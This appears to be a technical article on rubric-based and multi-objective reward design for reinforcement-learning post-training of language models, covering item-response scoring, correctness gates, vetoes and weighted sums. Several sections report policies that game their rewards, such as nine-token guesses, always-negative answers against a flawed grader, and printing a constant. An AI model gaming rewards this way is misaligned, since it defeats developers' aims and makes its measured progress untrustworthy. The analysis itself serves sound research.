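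That result doesn't show that separating the criteria was responsible, because the method also replaced ratings with comparisons, which suit matters of taste better, and introduced the criteria gradually. On another writing benchmark, its lead over the single rating was only 0.6 points. An experiment that compared stories on all the criteria at once would better isolate the effect of separating them.

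### Treating the verdicts as evidence

Summaries A and B got the same reward for different reasons. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose a way to tell such responses apart without having a judge decide. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of exams (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026). In that field, a student's answers are evidence about one underlying ability, and some questions reveal more about it than others. RRT treats a response as the student and the rubric items as the questions.

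The probability that response i meets item j is

P_ij = Φ(a_j (z_i − b_j)),

where z_i is the response's quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the item. The discrimination a_j, which must be positive, controls how steeply that chance rises with quality. This makes it a two-parameter model, since each item has an a and a b.

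To score a response, RRT considers each possible value of z and multiplies the probabilities of the verdicts the judge gave. It then multiplies the result by the height at z of a bell curve centered on zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The value of z with the largest product is the reward, which GRPO uses as usual.

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted items: naming the drug (easy, b = −1), giving the dose (medium, b = 0) and explaining missed doses (hard, b = 1). Setting every discrimination to 1 and using a standard bell curve gives the following estimates.

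| Names the drug | Gives the dose | Explains missed doses | Items met | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0.34 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.25 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | −0.34 |

Missing an easy item counts heavily against an otherwise good summary because good responses rarely miss one, and meeting a hard item counts heavily in favor of a weak summary because poor responses rarely meet one. With the more common logistic curve, responses that met the same number of items would still tie here.

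A small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from its wording and the prompt. After each training step, RRT estimates the quality of the new responses and then adjusts the network to fit the verdicts on those responses, so an item that was hard at the start of training can count as easy later.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training on the weighted sum raised the average share of items met from 71.0% to 73.4%, and RRT raised it to 75.1%. On the items in the medical and science data that the starting model found hard or very hard, RRT scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than summing. Responses after RRT training were also shorter.

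The gain over summing may not carry over to other models. RRT finished 0.2 points behind the sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck. RRT looks more useful for reducing the amount of judging. It can pick the items likely to reveal the most about the current responses, and with only half the items judged, it stayed within 0.1 points of summing all of them.

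### When there is more than one quality

RRT assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each item. That is plausible for a rubric full of medical facts, because a model that gets one fact about a drug right will probably get others right. The assumption may fail when responses that do better on correctness tend to do worse on matters of taste. If summaries with more safety detail tend to sound colder, no single quality makes a summary more likely to meet both the safety items and the warmth item.

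RRT can't give an item a negative discrimination. It can only push the discrimination toward zero, which leaves the item with little effect on the reward. Which item this happens to depends on the rest of the rubric. If most items concern facts, the estimated quality will follow accuracy, and warmth will hardly count. In a rubric mostly about style, the dose check could be the item that hardly counts. Labeling it "essential" wouldn't prevent this, because RRT doesn't use the assigned weights.

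Yazdani and colleagues found that their single quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the remainder came from items with similar wording. This is reassuring for rubrics like theirs, but they suggest that rubrics with explicit tradeoffs may need more than one quality. Before using RRT, a developer could grade a batch of responses and look for pairs of items that responses seldom meet together.

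Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) already use several scores in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. A language model sorts each rubric's items into shared capabilities, such as use of evidence or clarity, and the system tracks how well the policy does on each. The system then adjusts the advantages to favor responses that do better on the weakest capability, unless that would reverse the order of responses that the overall score and the score for that capability rank the same way. The method improved scientific question answering by up to 7.43 points over the starting model. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on creative work, where capabilities would probably conflict more.

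### Which items improve

A developer can see what the policy is learning by logging the separate verdicts, as in a training run by Rao and Callison-Burch. They had 402 prompts with detailed instructions and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on all but about a fifth, which they kept for validation. Experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no rubric items per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash judged each item in a separate call, and the reward was the normalized weighted sum of the verdicts.

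The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined over the last two passes. The decline isn't reward hacking, since the measured reward itself fell. On the 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. That gain is probably a little inflated, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint. When a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new responses, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

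The largest gains came on items about style, phrasing and format, while the policy still failed some items about content and facts. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the items by keyword and looked at only a few groups of responses per checkpoint, so this breakdown is rough, but it is what we should expect when the reward is a plain sum of item scores. A model with 4 billion parameters can learn to use bullet points from a few rewards, but it can't learn a fact from rewards if that fact never appears in its attempts. The total rose steadily up to the third pass, so someone watching only the total might have assumed that the answers were becoming more accurate.

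### Where the items come from

Whoever or whatever writes the rubric also decides how much taste can count. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to their models list style and empathy as possible topics, but class "helpful style" as optional and suggest an optional item if brevity matters. Optional items make up 22% of the items in the medical rubrics but, at a weight of 0.3 each, carry about 9% of the total weight, and some of them concern extra detail rather than style. This is sensible for a question about bicarbonate dosing, but the same instructions could give tone too little weight in a rubric for a condolence letter.

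Human rubric writers can include more criteria about taste, and they also include knowledge that models leave out. *RubricRAG* (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench and found that they missed much of the fine-grained clinical detail in the human ones. When the model was shown rubrics for similar questions, its own rubrics came closer to the human ones.

However, taste items can be unreliable even when people help write the rubric. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature majors helped develop a 16-item rubric and used it to grade 6 student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and spelling and suitable register accounted for 45% of that gap. The students' essays did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the graders agreed only weakly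 on those items.

All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were at the maximum, as were 70 of the 72 for register. Such items would be nearly useless as training rewards, because a point that every response in a group earns doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The differences that train the policy would come from items like creativity, where scores depend a lot on the reader, so they would be mostly noise even though the rubric's total looked high and stable.

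Another approach derives rubric items from preferences people have already expressed. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and ask it what explains the choice. The model writes "hard rules", which come from the prompt, and "principles", which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning and style. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the pair again, and the system discards the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the original label. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the remaining rubrics averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best existing judge of about the same size. Many of those benchmarks test instruction following, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge handles matters of taste.

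Preference pairs bring in taste items that nobody would have thought to list, but they also bring in the raters' biases. If raters chose an answer because it was long, the model may explain their choice with "covers the topic in depth". That item reproduces the label, so the filter keeps it. Jia and colleagues warn of this problem and keep preference labels out of the step that writes criteria for a new pair. The filter also tends to drop honest preferences that the model can't recognize, because it keeps a principle only when the model reaches the rater's verdict by applying it.

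*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to images, with criteria for composition and aesthetics as well as accuracy. It drafts five rubrics for each labeled pair, revises or discards those that fail to reproduce the label, and merges the rest into one rubric for the whole task. Adding the rubric raised three judges' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 points. But merging reduces many people's preferences to one standard. If some raters liked sparse images and others liked busy ones, the merged rubric must either favor one group or describe good composition so vaguely that the judge's existing preferences determine the score.

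## Combining correctness with other rewards

Under a weighted sum, a summary with dangerous advice can score higher than safer ones, as summary C did. A developer who wants correctness to come first can change the rule that combines the scores. Suppose summary A gives the right dose but exceeds the word limit and sounds flat, so it scores 1 for correctness, 0 for brevity and 0.4 for warmth. Summary B gets the dose wrong but is short and kind, so it scores 0, 1 and 0.9 on the same criteria.

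| Rule | Reward | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (correct + brief + warm) / 3 | 0.467 | 0.633 |
| Minimum | The lowest of the three scores | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint | brief + warm + μ × correct | 0.4 + μ | 1.9 |
| Gate | correct × (1 + brief + warm) / 3 | 0.467 | 0 |

The sum puts B first, because B gains 1.5 points on brevity and warmth and loses only 1 on correctness. The minimum gives both summaries 0, so comparing them provides no training signal. The gate leaves A's reward as it was and reduces B's to 0. RLR3's mask for essential criteria is another gate.

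A constraint applies to the policy's average, not to each response. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, in which training maximizes one primary reward while keeping the others above minimum levels. For the medical summary, a developer could maximize brevity plus warmth and require average correctness of at least 0.95. If the policy could write only A or B, the best policy that met this requirement would give 5% of patients summary B, which contains the wrong dose.

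The developer sets the required level of correctness, and training finds the weight μ that achieves it. This multiplier rises while average correctness is below 0.95 and falls while average correctness is above it. Training moves toward whichever of A and B has the higher reward, which is B when μ is below 1.5 and A when μ is above 1.5.

### Why a small weight can fail

A simpler fix is to keep the sum and give brevity less weight, but GRPO can cancel the change. Suppose the policy writes eight summaries of a difficult trial, all eight get the dose wrong, and four keep to the word limit. If we ignore warmth and give brevity a weight of 0.5, the four brief summaries get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the brief summaries get an advantage of +1. With a weight of 0.1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantage is still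 +1.

Li and colleagues give the general formula for a group of n responses with only two different rewards. If K responses have the higher reward, each of them gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), however small the difference between the rewards. If all eight summaries in a group are wrong and only one is brief, the brief one gets an advantage of +2.65.

The weight matters again once one summary is correct. In the table, the two weights add up to 1.

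| Group of eight | Responses | Advantage, brevity weight 0.5 | Advantage, brevity weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | 4 brief, wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| | 4 long, wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct | 1 long, correct | +0.77 | +2.61 |
| | 4 brief, wrong | +0.77 | −0.22 |
| | 3 long, wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Giving the other rewards a small weight protects correctness when a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, but not when every response in the group is wrong. Such groups can be common. If the policy is right 5% of the time on a prompt, about 66% of its groups of eight will contain no correct response.

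Dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the effect of the weight, since the brief summaries would then get +0.25 or +0.05. However, when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to call software tools, the model produced correctly formatted output 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

### Why the easier reward tends to win

Li and colleagues use a small model of training to show that adding rewards can fail even when some responses are both correct and brief. A policy faces one prompt and can aim for brevity, aim for correctness, or do neither and earn nothing. Two probabilities describe the first two strategies. Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response is both correct and brief. The success rate, ρ, is the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds when the response isn't both.

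| Strategy | Both | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for brevity | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

A combining rule f is symmetric if swapping the two rewards doesn't change the total. Being only correct then earns the same as being only brief, so the strategies' average rewards differ by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

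in favor of brevity. Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the rule is the plain average of the two rewards. Aiming for brevity earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Aiming for correctness earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Correctness loses even though attempts at it succeed 91% of the time, because a brief response is brief every time.

Their first theorem shows that, given this difference, GRPO drives the probability of aiming for brevity toward 1 from any starting policy. This holds if η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule is symmetric, never falls when a reward rises, and gives more for one satisfied criterion than for none. In one calculation, the policy began by aiming for correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5% of the time. It aimed for correctness more often at first, but brevity later took over. If correctness were really worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the quality of its responses would have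 risen at first, so a developer who checked only the early results would have seen an improvement. Quality would then have fallen toward 0.19, whereas always aiming for correctness would have given 0.83.

The theorem makes strong simplifications. It covers one prompt, fixed strategies and yes-or-no rewards, and it follows the average update, ignoring the randomness of sampled groups. It also describes only where training ends up, and getting there can take a very long time. One calculation, with ρ at 0.5 and η at 0.8, needed about a million updates. Highly compatible rewards may therefore never cause a collapse in a real training run.

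The takeover isn't always reward hacking. If the developer really values correctness at w_P and brevity at a smaller w_A, aiming for correctness is better only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. When the policy almost never gets a question right, the developer may prefer a short wrong answer to a long wrong one.

### Making other rewards depend on correctness

Li and colleagues' remedy is trust-anchored gating. One reward, the anchor, has to be satisfied before the others count:

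reward = R_anchor × (1 + Σ λ_k R_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k).

R_k is one of the other rewards and λ_k is its weight, which can't be negative. With correctness as the anchor and λ = 1 for both brevity and warmth, this gate produced the scores of 0.467 for summary A and 0 for summary B. A second theorem shows that with one additional reward, under the same simplifications, the probability of aiming for correctness tends to 1 for any positive λ and any ρ above 0. A wrong response always has the lowest possible reward, so it never has a positive advantage for standardization to magnify.

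The gate itself appears in earlier work, which Liu and colleagues credit for the conditioned reward they describe. That reward counts only if a more important reward reaches a threshold t. If brevity counts only for correct responses, the total reward is R_correct + R_correct × R_brief. This is twice the trust-anchored reward with λ = 1, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

What Li and colleagues add, besides the theorems, is a procedure for choosing the anchor. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, and then measures how far each copy has drifted:

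drift = average of [log π_copy(y | x) − log π_start(y | x)] / average length of y in tokens.

The responses y come from the trained copy. The reward whose copy drifts least becomes the anchor, and joint training restarts from the original model. The reasoning is that the original model almost never takes a shortcut, such as giving a bare guess to every problem, so a copy that has learned one produces text to which the original assigns very low probability.

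The result depends on which model writes the responses. For Qwen3-4B, the drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so the procedure chose correctness. If the drift had been measured on the original model's responses, it would have been 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, and the procedure would have chosen brevity, because those responses contain almost none of the new bare guesses.

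The procedure chose correctness in every setting that Li and colleagues tested, but they acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward. For example, a chat model already writes warmly, so training it on warmth alone might hardly change it. The procedure could then choose warmth as the anchor and reward a correct dose only in warm summaries. A developer who already knows that a correct dose matters most should choose it as the anchor directly.

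### How the rules performed in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps with two kinds of additional reward. One gave credit for responses under 200 tokens. The other imitated a flawed grader by giving credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. They scored the model by pass@4, the share of held-out problems that it solved in at least one of four attempts.

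| Rule | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
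| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the equal sum, the policy stopped working through the problems and wrote nine-token guesses, about a fifth of which were right. The gate kept most of the accuracy and cut the mean length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

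The minimum gives no credit to a short wrong answer, but it failed because it gives none to a long correct answer either. The reward therefore doesn't support the reasoning that the policy needs before it can learn to be brief. In the small model of training, aiming for brevity and aiming for correctness both earn η on average under this rule, so a quick guess that is sometimes right does as well as a real attempt. The gate avoids this by giving a long correct answer half of the full reward.

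The 0.9/0.1 weighting worked in one setting, Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same weighting led to negative answers 99.9% of the time and a pass@4 of 0.040. Every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to the same outcome on that model, and smaller weights only delayed it. A likely reason for the difference is that the larger model solved more problems, so fewer of its groups lacked a correct response. A developer would find it hard to predict whether the weighting will work for a new model.

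A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't make the equal sum work. At a strength of 0.01 the policy still collapsed, and at a strength of 1 it barely learned anything.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a single attempt was lower after training with gated brevity (43.8%) than after training on correctness alone (50.3%). Gated training also shortened responses to problems that the policy got wrong. Afterward, 16% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were correct and short, while 39% were wrong and short.

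How badly the sum fails with a brevity reward depends on the setup. The main experiments limited responses to 512 tokens, and the starting model averaged 497, so it was probably reaching the limit on many problems, which gave short answers an extra advantage. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 57.9% with the equal sum, 66.3% with the gate, and 70.8% with correctness alone. On two Llama models, gated brevity gave 65.7% and 62.7%, well below the 76.6% that both reached with correctness alone. Accuracy with the constraint also stayed above 60%. The negative-answer reward was more consistently harmful. Under the equal sum, it cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 4.4%, after most of the training had looked normal.

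All of these additional rewards were synthetic and checkable, as were those in a set of programming experiments, where rewarding fast programs taught the policy to print a constant without reading the input. None of the experiments included a taste judgment. Unlike brevity, warmth is scored in degrees by a judge, possibly inconsistently. The small model of training suggests that the danger depends on how reliably the policy can earn a reward without being correct. If a few stock phrases always satisfied the judge, warmth would probably behave much like brevity, but nobody has shown that with this method.

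*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a less artificial mixture. Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering, on a reward with five components. Training on a linear combination of them collapsed through reward hacking, and the book reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma then switched to a correctness gate with a smooth curve. But Verma also found that training on answer accuracy alone collapsed where training on the multi-part reward did not, and that without rewards for its behavior the agent made far too many tool calls. These are one developer's runs on a few GPUs, so they don't show how common either failure is, but they suggest that removing every additional reward isn't a safe default.

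### Limits on each reward

Constrained RLHF, an earlier remedy, started from a different problem, which is that raising a reward model's score improves responses only up to a point and then makes them worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using rewards that combine several simpler reward models. They found that correlation between the models shifts these points considerably, so testing each model alone can give the wrong limit.

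The method from Moskovitz and colleagues is meant to keep each reward within its useful range. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the method as a baseline, developers first train a policy to maximize the reward model with no penalty for drifting, and compare its scores with those of a more trusted "gold" model to find where quality peaks. They then train again, using multipliers as adaptive weights to hold the reward at that level. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The 2025 paper found that this left them high for too long after a constraint had been met, so it cut them off at the limits instead. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the right levels during a single run.

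A limit of this kind works well for warmth, since a summary can be too gushing. A patient gains nothing if extra endearments raise the warmth score from 0.8 to 1. But a limit on warmth wouldn't ensure that the summary gives the right dose.

The constraint in Li and colleagues' table adapts this method, but its weight could not fall below 0, whereas a multiplier in the original method can become negative and push an excessive reward back down. The constraint required at least half of the responses to be brief and raised the weight on brevity until they were. Once more than half were brief, the weight fell to 0 within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still ended up writing nine-token guesses, probably because by then it produced too few worked solutions to reinforce. Li and colleagues also did not test a constraint that sets a minimum level of correctness,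 which is the kind that matters most for the medical summary. Their result is therefore weak evidence against constraints in general.

### Normalizing each reward separately

A small weight works differently in GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, which normalizes each reward's advantages within the group before weighting and adding them. In the group with no correct summary and four brief ones, correctness contributes nothing and brevity contributes ±0.1 or ±0.5, depending on its weight. GDPO then normalizes again across the whole training batch, which contains groups for many prompts. A weight of 0.1 therefore keeps brevity small relative to correctness on other prompts, unless nearly every group in the batch lacks a correct response.

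In practice, changing the weights still didn't reliably change the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Standardization can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO was affected too. When one reward is much easier to earn, even a small weight may be enough for the policy to satisfy it fully.

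In a smaller model's training curves, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, and GRPO's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

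| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, the policy could not earn the length reward just by cutting a hard problem short, so more answers ran over the limit. The gate also made the effect of changing the length weight more predictable. The gate and separate normalization each helped, and the policy trained with both beat the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues don't report a policy trained on correctness alone in this comparison, so the length reward's effect on accuracy is unknown.

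These results look much milder than the collapse to nine-token guesses that Li and colleagues reported, which happened under separate normalization as well as under the sum. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, a similar method that lacks the final normalization across the batch, but Verma also counts GDPO among the ideas that failed. The length limits probably explain much of the difference. A capable reasoning model can solve many problems correctly in 4,000 tokens, while few of Qwen3-4B's early solutions fitted into 200. A medical summary that has to give a dose in 150 words is closer to the first case, though a 15-word limit would make it closer to the second.

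Some additional rewards don't compete with correctness. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, and gave it to wrong programs as well as right ones. On one benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO, while the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. A correct program always runs without errors, so a policy that learns to write correct programs also earns this reward. In the small model of training, by contrast, aiming for correctness often means giving up the other reward. Before adding a reward without a gate, a developer can ask whether every correct response would earn it, which is true of a reward for naming the drug but not of one for sounding warm.

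### Taking credit away for a confirmed fault

A gate withholds credit until a check succeeds, while a veto removes credit when a judge finds a specific fault. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Apart from a basic format reward, the reward is

R = 0.5 × R_answer + 0.5 × R_rubric,

where R_answer is 1 if the final answer is right, and R_rubric is the weighted share of the positive rubric items that the response meets. The rubric also lists pitfalls, such as a common hallucination. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into one, the response loses both halves of the reward.

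Under this rule, summary C's advice to stop the drug without asking a doctor would reduce its rubric score from 0.77 to 0. A wrong dose would need its own entry in the list of pitfalls, because otherwise a summary with the wrong answer could still earn 0.5 for its supporting details.

Gates and vetoes also differ when the judge gives no verdict, for example because a call to the judge model fails. Tian and colleagues retry the call up to three times. If it still fails, a missing verdict on the answer counts as 0, but a missing verdict on a pitfall doesn't trigger the veto. Withholding the veto prevents a technical fault from removing a good response's reward, but it also lets some bad responses keep theirs.

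A long list of pitfalls makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly reports each pitfall 3% of the time, and its errors are independent, a flawless response has a 9% chance of being vetoed with three pitfalls and a 26% chance with ten. It makes sense to keep vetoes for serious faults that a judge can recognize reliably, and to use small penalties for lesser ones.

Tian and colleagues' model averaged 66.25 on general and academic image questions when trained on the final answer alone, and 67.74 when they added the rubric to the reward. Normalizing each item separately and crediting only the text up to the relevant sentence raised the average to 68.04. They didn't test the veto on its own, so its contribution is unknown. The answer-only run used different batch sizes from the main rubric run, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

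### What a gate costs

A gate makes the whole reward depend on one check, so errors in that check matter more than they would if the rewards were added together. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that depend on style can change what the policy learns.

Suppose two summaries both give the right dose and keep to the word limit. The first gives the dose as "one 20 mg tablet with your breakfast" and scores 0.9 for warmth. The second gives it as "20 mg once daily" and scores 0.4. The extractor misses the dose 30% of the time in the first wording and 5% in the second.

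| Rule | Average reward, warm wording | Average reward, plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.7 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.87 | (0.95 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.78 |
| Gate | 0.7 × 2.9 / 3 = 0.68 | 0.95 × 2.4 / 3 = 0.76 |

The warm wording still has the higher average reward under the sum, but the policy would learn to write stiffly under the gate. A developer reading the training logs might then conclude that warmth conflicts with accuracy, when the real problem is the extractor. Before using a check as a gate, developers should measure how often it rejects correct responses in each style the policy might use.

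The opposite error, accepting a wrong dose, also does more harm, because a response that wrongly passes the check gets credit for everything else as well. In RLR3's audit, 18% of adversarial responses received undeserved credit, and a policy that found such a weakness would keep using it.

Gating also causes a problem when correct responses are rare. If the gate gives every response in a group 0, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, and the computation is wasted. Adding the rewards together would be worse, because it would train the policy to give brief, wrong responses.

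| Chance that a response is correct | Groups of 8 with none correct | Groups of 64 with none correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | Almost none |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

Requiring several things at once makes groups with no reward more common. Li and colleagues' method assumes one primary goal, and they leave multiple primary goals to future work. The medical summary has at least two, the dose and the main warning. If the policy gets each right 30% of the time and the two are independent, it gets both right 9% of the time. The share of groups of eight responses with no reward then rises from 6% with one requirement to 47% with both.

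Partial credit for correctness can help. In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded the proportion of tests that a program passed, and gave the length reward only to programs that passed all of them. The policy could still learn something about correctness from a group with no perfect program, without being rewarded for brevity. For the medical summary, the developer could give some credit for the right amount with the wrong frequency, and reward warmth and brevity only when both amount and frequency are right. Verma similarly recommends imitating good examples first, adding partial credit if the reward stays at 0, and adding a gate if the policy starts to exploit the other components.

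Once the policy is nearly always correct, the gate stops affecting the ranking. Suppose all eight summaries in a group have the right dose and keep to the limit, seven score 0.6 for warmth, and one scores 0.7. Standardization gives the summary that scored 0.7 an advantage of +2.65. This magnifies a difference of 0.1 in a judge's opinion of tone, which may be only noise, just as standardization magnified differences in brevity among wrong answers.

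## Setting the weights and showing the tradeoffs

A gate can put correctness first, but the developer still has to decide how much brevity to give up for warmth among summaries that state the right dose. In a weighted sum, the weights set that exchange rate. If brevity has a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4, gaining 0.3 in warmth makes up for losing 0.2 in brevity, whether the summary starts out cold or very warm. If the developer would refuse that trade in both cases, the weights need to change. If they would refuse it in only one, they need a rule other than a weighted sum, because fixed weights apply the same rate to both.

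The exchange rate also depends on the units. If the judge scores warmth from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the same weight gives warmth four times the influence. GDPO normalizes each score separately, so its weights set the exchange rate between standard deviations instead of points. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group and warmth has one of 0.05, equal weights make 0.05 points of warmth worth as much as 0.5 points of correctness.

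*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how to check a weight before training. Its search agents earn a score from 0 to 1 for how well their answer matches the reference, plus a bonus of 0.25 times a second 0-to-1 score for progress in finding the right information. The bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one. But the bonus can change the order of partly correct answers. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with full search progress gets 0.75, which beats an answer that scores 0.7 with none.

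The researchers chose the weight by applying several candidates to 3,840 saved attempts and counting how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers to the same question. This requires no training and doesn't use the test results. For the medical summary, a developer could also read the reversed pairs to see which summaries each weight favors.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose the policy can write a summary in three ways, which score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) for warmth and brevity.

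| Rule | Warm and long (1, 0) | Middling (0.45, 0.45) | Cold and brief (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

No choice of weights gives the middling summary the highest total. If warmth has a weight of w and brevity has a weight of 1 − w, the three summaries' totals are w, 0.45 and 1 − w, and either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. Yet many patients would choose the middling summary, and neither of the others beats it on both criteria.

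All three summaries are on the Pareto front, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the results that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. On a graph, a straight line between the two extremes passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the middling summary lies below it, in a dent in the front. A weighted sum can only select points on or above such lines. If the middling summary scored (0.55, 0.55), it would win with equal weights.

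*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), on multi-objective reinforcement learning, shows the problem in Deep-Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine can collect a modest treasure nearby or travel longer for a bigger one. Eleven weightings of a linear sum missed solutions in the dented part of the front. A Chebyshev rule, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result, found several of them but not all. If the ideal is (1, 1) and both weights are 1, the largest shortfall among our three summaries is 0.55 for the middling one and 1 for each of the others, so the Chebyshev rule would select the middling one.

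Rules like these can be harder to train with, as the minimum was in Li and colleagues' experiments. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried nonlinear rules with PPO, and one variant made the training signal so noisy that PPO's limits on each update couldn't control it. Nonlinear rules may also be unnecessary. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses a Chebyshev rule to improve the software around AI agents, points out that the rule's advantage matters only when the objectives conflict. In one of its experiments, the last round of search produced a design that was best on both objectives, so any sensible weights would have selected it.

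### Why a mixture is not a compromise

A policy could also write the warm, long summary half the time and the cold, brief one the other half. It would average 0.5 on both warmth and brevity, which is higher than the middling summary scores on either, but every patient would get a summary that is either long or cold.

Whether the mixture counts as better depends on whether the developer averages the scores before or after combining them. Suppose the combined score is the lower of the two scores. Averaging first gives the mixture 0.5, but combining first gives it 0, because each of its summaries has a lower score of 0. A policy that always writes the middling summary gets 0.45 either way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined result of zero every time someone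 uses it.

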